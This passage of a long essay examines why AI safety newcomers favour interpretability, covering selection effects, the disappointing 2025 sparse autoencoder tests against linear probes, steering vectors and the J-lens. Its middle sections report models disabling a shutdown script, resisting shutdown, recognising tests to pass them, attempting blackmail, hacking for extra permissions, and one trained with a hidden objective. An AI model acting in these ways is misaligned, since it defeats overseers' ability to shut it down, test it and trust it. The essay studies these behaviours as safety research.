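In a later review of the post, plex stood by its main claim that interpretability is not enough to save the world and could well speed up AI development. Plex also acknowledged that commenters had raised other reasons for the field's dominance. One is that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs. This incentive can influence students directly, without any company planning it. A student might choose interpretability because the skills will still be useful if a career in safety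 doesn't work out.

### Easy problems and beautiful ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in AI safety work on problems that are easy to make progress on, instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

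He describes two ways this happens, the first of which is selection. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field together. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge between them. He soon has some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. In this way the field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone being lazy or foolish.

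Selection of this kind can have a large effect even if newcomers have no preference. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two areas, and each year 80% of those in the easier area stay, compared with 40% in the harder one. After two years, 32 people remain in the easier area and 8 in the harder one, so the easier area has four-fifths of those who remain. These numbers are invented, but they show why a head count of established researchers is weak evidence of what first attracted them.

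The second way is "flinching". Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and glimpses its hardest part, which is what to do when a model can tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She sees nowhere to begin, so she turns back to something easier and finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth thinks she often needs no justification, because her friends encourage her enough by treating her work as useful.

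Wentworth's examples are not about interpretability, but the modular addition project had several of the attractions he describes, such as quick feedback and a definite result. It was also beautiful, so in practice it is hard to tell whether people choose such a project for its ease or its beauty. These are still different faults, since a beautiful problem can take years of hard work and an easy one can be dull.

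The two diagnoses call for opposite remedies. Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc because, in his experience, they can see how to start on problems that leave others stuck. But if the trouble is that clever people can't resist an intriguing puzzle, like the physicist in Munroe's comic strip, recruiting more physicists could make it worse.

Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other researchers think and that they will find him unfair. One reviewer objected to the speculation, calling it armchair psychologizing. Another wrote that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. In his selection model, Wentworth allows that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

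His account explains why people stay in interpretability better than why they enter it. Apart's participants chose interpretability when they signed up, before they had got stuck on anything harder or had any results to encourage them. They may well have heard that beginners can make progress in it. One of Segerie's commenters thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on. Segerie disagreed, saying that he had seen plenty of young researchers who were unproductive at it and that writing code was not the same as making progress.

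### What newcomers say about themselves

It is unclear whether anyone has asked a large group of newcomers why they chose interpretability. TARA asked its participants before and after the programme how motivated they were to pursue a career in AI safety, but that question doesn't cover why someone prefers one area to another.

A few people have publicly explained why interpretability interests them. Strad, a recent graduate who works in the technology industry and wants to learn more about AI safety, is drawn to it partly by "pure excitement and curiosity" about how models store the meaning of the world in mathematical structures, and partly by the difference the research could make to safety. Strad found an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, very persuasive about the safety benefits, in part because Anthropic has a reputation for caution and had invested in an interpretability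 start-up.

This short post contains most of the rival explanations. Strad's interest had revived about a week earlier, after Strad watched a discussion with Anthropic's interpretability team, so exposure and the speakers' prestige both played a part. Strad repeats Amodei's point that independent researchers can do meaningful work without large computing resources, and recommends telling people that the skills are marketable. According to Strad, Amodei also presents the field as very interesting when he calls for more people to join it. Curiosity comes first in Strad's account, but Strad might be no better able than anyone else to tell whether curiosity alone would have been enough.

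Segerie wanted to reuse his mathematics, the ARENA organiser had found other alignment research uninteresting, and Strad had a different mixture of reasons. Three people are too few to establish how common each reason is, but their differences make it unlikely that one explanation covers everybody. Another of Segerie's commenters guessed that attractiveness was the strongest factor in the field's popularity. This may be true, but the practical explanations are strong enough to leave it in doubt.

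### How to find out

MATS may already have data that would partly answer this question. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and according to an analysis of that round, MATS asked them to describe their background, experience and motivation and to choose the research tracks that interested them. Researchers could remove the names, sort the stated motivations by type and compare them across research areas. However, applicants write to impress, and someone drawn to interpretability by its intellectual appeal has good reason to tell a safety programme that they care about reducing risk, so the applications probably understate that appeal.

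ARENA could run a simpler check by looking at which projects participants chose in the rounds with the three-week syllabus, where they spent a week on each main subject before choosing. If participants in 2023 chose interpretability mostly because the course and the people around it focused on that subject, projects in the three-week rounds should be spread more evenly. If nearly all participants still choose interpretability, the subject's appeal becomes a better explanation, although outside reputation and job prospects would remain possible causes.

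An experiment would be more convincing. The organisers of a training programme could prepare equally good tutorials in interpretability, control, evaluations and scalable oversight, and find equally well-regarded mentors for each. They would randomly assign newcomers to versions of the programme that each differ in one respect, and record which project each person chose.

| Possible reason | What the organisers change | Result that would support it |
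|---|---|---|
| Intellectual appeal | Present the same interpretability project as a mystery to some and as routine testing to others | Fewer people choose the routine version |
| Teaching and mentors | Give some groups today's unequal provision and others equal provision | Interpretability loses much of its lead in the equal groups |
| Belief in its impact | Give some groups a strong written case for another area | Those groups move towards that area |
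| Status and jobs | Hide the mentors' employers from some groups | Interpretability loses ground when the employers are hidden |
| Ease of progress | Offer some groups projects that all give a first result equally soon | Interpretability loses ground in those groups |

The experiment would need more people than a single course can provide. Suppose half of newcomers normally choose interpretability and one of these changes would cut that share to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 170 people in each of the two groups. ARENA had 29 in-person participants in its January 2026 round, so testing one explanation would take about a dozen such rounds. A programme with thousands of applicants could do it in a year, for example by sending applicants different versions of the project descriptions before they state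 their preferences.

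## Has the appeal misled researchers about how useful the work is?

Newcomers who choose interpretability for its beauty do no harm if the beautiful work is also the useful work. But people who enjoy a method may overrate it, keep at it too long, or forget to compare it with less interesting methods. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best test case. Much of the field took it up in 2023 with high hopes, and in 2025 some of its most enthusiastic users tested it on practical tasks and published disappointing results.

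### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model rarely stands for a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field's tools, illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Combinations let a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, since a hundred neurons can make 4,950 pairs. But a researcher who sees only that the first neuron is active can't tell whether it is part of "cat" or "chair".

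An SAE is a second network meant to separate these combinations. It takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call each entry a feature. The SAE is trained to rebuild the original activations from the features alone. Researchers hope that, if only a few features are active at once, each will match one concept that a person can name.

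Training trades off two quantities. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Sparsity is about how many features are active at once: the fewer, the sparser. In one common version, researchers set a price, λ, for each active feature, and training looks for the lowest total of

(reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose that, in the three-neuron example, a text is mostly about a cat but contains a hint of a chair, a tenth as strong. The cat contributes (1, 1, 0) and the chair (0.1, 0, 0.1), so the activations are (1.1, 1, 0.1). With the cat feature alone, the SAE's closest copy is (1.05, 1.05, 0), which has a total squared error of 0.015. Adding the chair feature removes this error but adds another λ to the total, so if λ is above 0.015, the total is lower without the chair. A lower λ produces a more faithful copy,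 with more active features for the researcher to make sense of.

Neither number measures whether a person can understand the features or whether the model itself uses them. Researchers can improve both numbers and still not know whether the SAE would help them catch a model lying.

### High hopes and an early warning

In 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to turn tangled activations into readable concepts. Researchers found a feature that appeared to represent God in a model with only 512 neurons, and according to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

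Sceptics were already asking how much the field's explanations accounted for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, Nanda debated this with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. They discussed one way to score an explanation. Researchers first replace one component of a model with its average output, which makes the model worse at predicting text. They then replace that component with code that does what the explanation claims, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

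The participants put the figure at perhaps 10–20% for induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences. Nanda's best example was a component in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating earlier words when it shouldn't. His MATS scholars could recover 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

The sceptics thought even 90% might be far too low. By this kind of measure, GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019, achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because predicting text is mostly a matter of knowing basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation could therefore score well while covering only abilities that nobody worries about. One sceptic estimated that anything below 98% would leave GPT-4 performing like its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and put the threshold for large models at about 99%.

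Nanda doubted that researchers needed 99%. He thought the differences that matter for safety were concentrated in a few places where the stronger model gets something right, so a partial explanation might capture them. But he agreed that the field was not yet useful for practical tasks outside interpretability, and suggested that very good SAEs might clear up much of the mess. One sceptic called this hope coherent but said it needed its own argument, because the existing results couldn't support it. The sceptics wanted researchers to try to do something useful with their tools and compare the results with those of other methods.

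### The 2025 tests

Nanda's team eventually ran that sort of comparison. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests containing a jailbreak, which is text that bypasses a model's safeguards. They used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model.

The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses only a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

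The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. But a linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it might also learn accidental patterns in the training examples. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features should avoid those patterns and do better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. The hard test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as requests to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

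The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that the SAE features would do better there. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

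The SAEs also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's rebuilt activations, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Rebuilt activations can therefore be good enough for routine cases but lack information that matters in unusual ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could score well by using punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before running the main comparison. They admit that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clue.

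In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on a wider range of datasets. They also found that simpler methods generally did better, and that they could find problems in datasets about as well without SAEs. Two of the five researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had also worked on the DeepMind test, so the results aren't fully independent. But other groups reported poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, though the DeepMind team suspected that a better simple probe would match it.

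DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, but no longer thought that a little more work would make models easy to read. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argued that researchers should study a large model's higher-level patterns, because it is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking every molecule. The success of linear probes fits this advice fairly well, since a probe finds one broad pattern without explaining how the network produces it. Still, a poor result for SAEs does not show that reverse engineering as a whole must fail.

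### What DeepMind's team concluded

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had moved from near-complete reverse engineering to whatever methods helped with particular safety problems. The team said it had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own and other people's.

The SAE episode was its main example. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged new designs by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected it, and the researchers could not say what a smaller error would let them do or how small it needed to be. They felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs, they had learned little about whether the method would lead to readable models. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,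 a post by the researchers behind the wider study of SAE probes, also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Google DeepMind says its researchers learned far more from "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. The goal might be to find hidden aims in powerful future systems. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can give a current model a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who don't know it can find it. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make a researcher more confident of having got closer to the goal, and lower reconstruction error failed this test.

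Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a badly designed test but miss a model that lies strategically. The team recommends checking regularly whether a task still measures progress toward the goal.

It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of the team's own experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the network. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown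 after the same change, so the explanation may not fit every model.

### Elegance or ordinary trial and error?

A Google DeepMind team says that interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", have a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and that this often leads to poor tactical decisions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising early results repeatedly fooled them, and the improvements disappeared each time they worked hard on a simpler alternative.

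But people may want a method to succeed for many reasons, including the time they have already put into it. A team recruiting others to a new strategy has some reason to describe its old one as a temptation. People also find it easier to call a method too seductive after it has failed.

SAEs were a reasonable thing to try, and the work on them looks like ordinary research on a hard question. Neurons that represent several concepts were a real obstacle, and SAEs offered a plausible way around it that nobody could judge without trying. Nanda's team tested a prediction that could fail, and published the result when it did. Even afterwards, Smith and colleagues weren't sure what had gone wrong. The model might have no simple concept of harmful intent, or it might have one that the SAEs didn't learn. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten a linear probe.

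The choice of metric doesn't seem to reflect much love of elegance either. Reconstruction error at a given sparsity is a convenient number that each new design can improve a little, and researchers throughout machine learning chase such numbers. As the team itself points out, it is also common in the field to build something complicated and then find that a simple method works better.

The delay is harder to excuse, because linear probes were a standard tool and sceptics had asked for such comparisons in December 2023. When the team finally made one, it was surprised by how well the linear probe did. People who had found SAEs dull would probably have checked linear probes sooner. So the appeal may well have prolonged the mistake, though it probably did not cause it by itself. The people affected were among the most experienced in the field, so learning more about interpretability does not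 seem to offer much protection.

### Finding a hidden goal

Other experiments suggest that looking inside models can be useful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim: to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, even where it believed their preferences were flawed. Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model, and three found it. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal its aim.

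Google DeepMind praises this as a proxy task that is really about understanding a model, but notes that the investigators' dataset contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so parts of the solution amounted to a sophisticated text search. Investigators of a real system might have no such documents. The experiment shows that SAEs can give investigators useful leads, but it is much weaker evidence that the teams needed SAEs, since they also had other ways to find the aim.

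SAEs seem to be most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Two MATS scholars supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study why models hallucinate when they found features that seemed to be active when a model had information about the subject of a question. By changing these features, they could make a model invent facts about an unfamiliar subject, or respond that it didn't know about a familiar one. They could not have got this idea from a linear probe, because researchers have to choose a concept before building a probe for it.

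### Making a model less aware of a test

A stronger practical result came from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests could therefore no longer show how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

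Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a partial remedy. They compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector" representing awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model was working, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind researchers, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple vector, although during their SAE work they would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier.

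The 8% figure depends on what the vector changed. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have made the model misbehave for that reason. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team also found that several vectors could stop the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, so results vary with the choice of vector.

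This success complicates both sides of the argument about appeal. Interpretability researchers solved a serious problem in testing a leading model, using skills they had learned by studying model internals. But they understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and their technique was simple. DeepMind's team doesn't count the work as mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was a way to control the model. On the other hand, the project began because someone was curious what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, and the model blackmailed more. A rule against following interesting questions might have prevented the discovery.

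### New results in 2026

SAEs have had a mixed record since then. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but if SAEs miss most of the known features in a test, researchers have little reason to assume that the features they find in a language model are the right ones.

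Anthropic has nevertheless kept using SAEs in safety checks. Astral Codex Ten describes how the company used one to investigate Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions. The investigators found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it should avoid. So the researchers could not tell from a feature's readable label what blocking it would do, and had to find out by experiment.

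The most discussed result of the year is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It turns a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say. The researchers build it by measuring how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's chance of saying each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which removes links that exist only in one context and leaves general connections between patterns of activations and words.

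They applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. After that, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0 of 180. The model still refused in most runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

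Anthropic asked outside experts for their views and published them in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda, who wrote one of the commentaries, warned that the blackmail result might partly reflect a simpler effect. If the intervention stops a model from writing words such as "test", its later reasoning may change because those words are absent. He still expected some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail in the about 52 runs where it did not mention a test. At the 7% rate, about four of those runs should have contained an attempt.

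Overall, Nanda judged that the lens would be "useful (but limited)", much like SAEs but cheaper and easier to build. He expected it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour more reliably than it could confirm them, and to produce many false alarms. One case particularly impressed him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ignored fabricated search results, and the lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggested that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda said he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself.

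With two MATS scholars, he also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. The results supported the paper's main claims. The tests on typing errors and several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the researchers had made mistakes.

Although Nanda led a team that had adopted a practical strategy, he found the paper's claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory "by far the most interesting" part. He judged the lens's usefulness separately, and was persuaded of the claim about working memory but only "somewhat persuaded" that the lens was useful in practice. He said he wanted to try it in audits of Google's Gemini models.

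Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, opens by comparing language models to the human mind: people can report some of their thoughts but don't notice their brain adjusting their posture. Nanda thought this analogy was the paper's least interesting claim, though he granted that it seemed to have led to useful predictions. The analogy is probably what many readers will remember, but the lens can help an auditor whether or not the comparison with human consciousness holds up.

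### The case for ambitious work

Some researchers think DeepMind's team gave up on full understanding too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working in future systems if people know why it works. This matters because the first very powerful systems may look quite different from today's.

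Gao says that researchers doing ambitious work can measure their progress. They can delete everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in GPT-2 Small used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team used new models that it had trained to be easier to understand, so the comparison is uneven. Gao expects the method to extend to parts of existing models, but his team has not yet shown this.

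One commenter replied that no human could ever hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and asked why the work should be called ambitious if it aims only to give better answers to particular questions. A supporter answered that the practical methods are limited, because training a model to remove a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign, whereas a deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that each gets something important right and misses something else.

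Gao's test is stricter than reconstruction error, because deleting the rest of the network can prove an explanation wrong. But it doesn't show how good the score must be before the method helps with a safety problem, which DeepMind's team also couldn't determine for SAEs. Gao describes progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, but gives no result on a safety task. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious interpretability work by its results on safety tasks, though it still wants some people to pursue that work.

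The two sides also have different timescales in mind. Gao's supporter thinks a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but it particularly values work that would be useful in the next two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

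## What would these newcomers have done otherwise?

Whether interpretability's appeal harms AI safety depends on what newcomers would have done otherwise. The field benefits if interpretability attracts a physicist who would have joined a hedge fund, but not if it draws a student away from a more valuable control project.

### A simple model

A little algebra shows how recruitment and displacement combine. Count a person in other safety work as worth 1, a person in interpretability as worth v, and a person outside safety as worth 0. Let s be the share of interpretability's entrants who would otherwise have joined other safety work. On average, each entrant adds v and costs the other areas s:

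net gain per entrant = v − s

Suppose an entrant's interpretability work is worth v times the safety work they might have done instead, and a share s of entrants would have done that other work. Safety then gains v − s per entrant on average, and breaks even when s equals v. For illustration, if v is 0.5, safety loses 0.2 per entrant when s is 0.7 but gains 0.1 when s is 0.4. If interpretability is worth at least as much as the alternatives, so that v is 1 or more, its appeal can't do any harm, however many people it displaces.

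If interpretability work did more harm than good, even the newcomers it brought into AI safety would make things worse. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie takes this possibility seriously, because companies can use a better understanding of models to build more powerful ones. His example is research on induction heads, which he says led to better model designs. His evidence was thin, though. He quotes Peter Barnett, who had seen only two papers in which interpretability advanced language models, both from the same lab.

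Assigning zero value to work outside safety is also a simplification. Someone who would otherwise have made AI more powerful at a leading company may do harm there, so drawing them into interpretability would be worth more than v. Segerie mentions nerd-sniping senior researchers for this purpose, but only as a joke.

People also change fields. If a share m of entrants later move to other safety work, the formula becomes:

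net gain per entrant = (1 − m)v + m − s

Suppose v = 0.5 and s = 0.6. If everyone stays in interpretability, safety loses 0.1 per entrant. If 20% move on, it breaks even, and if 30% do, it gains 0.05. These figures assume the movers leave at once. If the 30% first spend a quarter of their careers in interpretability, the gain shrinks to about 0.01, and if they spend half, it becomes a loss of 0.025. Interpretability could therefore work as the honeypot Segerie describes, but only if enough people leave it fairly early.

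The model also assumes that each extra person adds to an area's output, which isn't true where people compete for a fixed number of places. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers. If a strong applicant chooses an interpretability mentor over a control mentor, the control mentor takes someone else, and control loses only the difference between what the two applicants would have produced. In such a programme, how many places the organisers give each subject matters far more than one applicant's preference.

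### What the alumni data show

Researchers would need to know what entrants would have done without interpretability to measure s, and to track people's research areas over several years to measure m. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but the published results include neither s nor m.

Survey responses from MATS alumni suggest that many stay in AI safety. In a table covering 106 of the respondents, at least 83% of every cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. The written summary gives a lower range, 50–80% or more, without explaining the difference. MATS also warns that replying was optional and that successful alumni were probably keener to reply. Even with a perfect figure, we couldn't work out s, because some of these people would have reached a safety job without MATS. We couldn't work out m either, because the table groups interpretability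 with all other safety work.

Respondents could also say how MATS had helped them. They most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). These would all carry over to another research area, so moving may be fairly easy, but the survey doesn't show how many people have moved.

The rest of the evidence on s is testimony, and it varies by group. Nanda believes that many people in mechanistic interpretability would not otherwise be working on safety, which would make s low. But the students in Segerie's 2023 figures had already come to an AI safety course or hackathon, so s was probably higher among them. However, Segerie also saw people lose motivation after interpretability mentors turned them down. If such people tend to give up on safety instead of trying another area, interpretability draws fewer people away from other safety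 work than their interest in safety would suggest.

The evidence on m is just as patchy. Some researchers, such as Daniel Tan, have left the field. Segerie noted in 2023 that the safety organisations Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly turned away from interpretability. But he also noted new interpretability teams at Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, so people were moving in both directions.

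MATS could probably estimate both numbers for its own applicants. In summer 2026, about 600 of them reached the stage of choosing mentors, who then ranked them. Researchers could follow the applicants who narrowly missed or narrowly got an interpretability place. For this group, s would be high if most of those who missed were doing other safety work three years later, and low if most had gone into finance or software. The later careers of those who got in would give m. This would still reveal little about a physicist who had never heard of AI safety, because everyone in the comparison had cared enough to apply.

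### What Segerie wanted people to do instead

In the model, interpretability's value is relative to other safety work, so it depends on which work a critic has in mind. Segerie listed several alternatives he thought promising, and gave most space to technical work for AI governance, such as finding reliable ways to audit, license and monitor AI systems. He also wanted benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and demonstrations that would make the risks vivid to the public. He thought people could make the demonstrations with existing models, and that most of the effort would go into video editing, finding good stories and getting them seen.

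He wrote that Rob Miles and AI Explained, who do outreach through videos about AI, "have plausibly reduced risks more than all interpretability research combined". He also advised readers to ask what Dan Hendrycks would do, and pointed out that Hendrycks was not doing interpretability.

Richard Ngo disagreed with both remarks and singled them out when he complained that Segerie had not argued for his alternatives. The main argument he could find Segerie making for them was that anything that helps people coordinate is valuable. Ngo agreed that coordination is great, but thought most research on it was shallow, in that it helps people act now without helping them work out how to do better in the long term.

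Segerie defended his priorities on the grounds that extreme risks from AI could arrive soon. He said he would be happy to put effort back into alignment once people were sure of avoiding disasters from misuse and gross negligence. If he is right about the timing, shallow help now could be worth more than deep understanding later. But neither of them estimated how much good an extra person would do in either kind of work, so we can't tell from their exchange whether v is above or below 1.

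Segerie's point about technical governance had better support than Ngo's reply suggests, because he quoted Ngo's own career advice. Ngo had written that someone with no background could very plausibly advance knowledge of a governance topic within six months. This answers the worry that beginners might be unable to contribute to governance, though it doesn't show that governance work is worth more than interpretability.

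Another of Segerie's suggestions rested on his expectation that advanced models would do much of their reasoning in readable English, which he thought would be far easier to monitor than their internals. He put the chance that this would hold at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had set out the idea in detail, gave it 20%. By July 2025 Nanda was telling Wiblin that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning was convenient but fragile, because developers who train a model to write nicer-looking thoughts may teach it to hide the bad ones. Segerie's prediction is about more powerful systems, so it remains open, but a newcomer who followed his advice in 2023 would have started early on a useful line of work.

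### Which of that work still needs people?

Some of the work on Segerie's list has become easier to enter. MATS's summer 2026 round had tracks in technical governance and in policy and strategy, though none of its five tracks was for outreach. ARENA now spends a week on evaluating language models, including the skills needed for dangerous-capability benchmarks. A new track shows that beginners can enter an area, but not whether the area has enough people. The large number of applications to MATS doesn't show this either, because an area can need more researchers and still have no mentor free to train them.

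Demonstrations have partly become a research subject. Segerie did not want anyone to make AI more dangerous for a demonstration, but elsewhere in his post he described building small models of deception for study as a neglected idea. Researchers now build such model organisms, including one with a hidden aim that four teams investigated in 2025.

Adversarial robustness, making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, seems the most likely area to have stayed neglected. Segerie included it in his list and called one version of it the only plan that somewhat excited him. Two years later, Nanda worried that few people seemed excited about directly making AI safe. His examples of such work were adversarial robustness, scalable oversight, and ways to detect subtle misalignment that would still work if developers trained models against them. But he was describing what people talked about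 in mid-2025. It is a reasonable guess that these areas still need people in 2026, but there is less reason to think that governance or benchmarks do.

### Is interpretability crowded or neglected?

Nanda and Dario Amodei seem to disagree about whether interpretability has too many people. Nanda expects it to be oversubscribed, but Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we need many more" academic and independent researchers.

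Nanda is talking about interpretability's share of the people in AI safety, while Amodei compares interpretability with AI as a whole, where new models get far more attention. Amodei addresses researchers in companies and universities, as well as scientists from other fields. He thinks neuroscientists especially should consider interpretability, since they could collect data much more easily from artificial networks than from brains. Nanda agrees with him about the wider field, and told Wiblin that a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety, including mechanistic interpretability.

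Amodei and Nanda can both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, 300 of them on interpretability, when the world needs 10,000 people in safety, including 1,500 in interpretability. Interpretability would then have only a fifth of the people it needs, as Amodei might complain, but it would also have 30% of the safety field when it should have 15%, as Nanda might complain.

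A neuroscientist who answers Amodei's call probably has an s close to 0, so AI safety benefits even if interpretability is worth little. A student choosing between two safety fellowships has an s close to 1. But a single essay reaches both kinds of people. Strad, the recent graduate partly won over by an essay of Amodei's, already wanted to learn more about AI safety.

Academics may also put people off interpretability. Amodei worried about reports that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be pretexts, though he wasn't sure the reports were true. If they were, academics could have been reluctant to accept interpretability while safety programmes had more applicants for it than they could take.

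Amodei and Nanda disagree about what interpretability can achieve. Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a sort of brain scan for AI within five to ten years. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other area of safety, to make people confident that a model isn't deceiving them, though he thinks a moderately reliable method would be very helpful. So Amodei would probably give v a higher value. He also has a business interest in the field. He wrote that Anthropic was hiring interpretability researchers, investing in start-ups and hoping to gain a commercial advantage from their work.

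### When a science crowds around what is easy

Nobody has measured whether AI safety researchers crowd into the wrong areas, but biologists have studied a similar problem in their own field. Humans have about 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and most research focuses on about 2,000 of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to find out why in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*.

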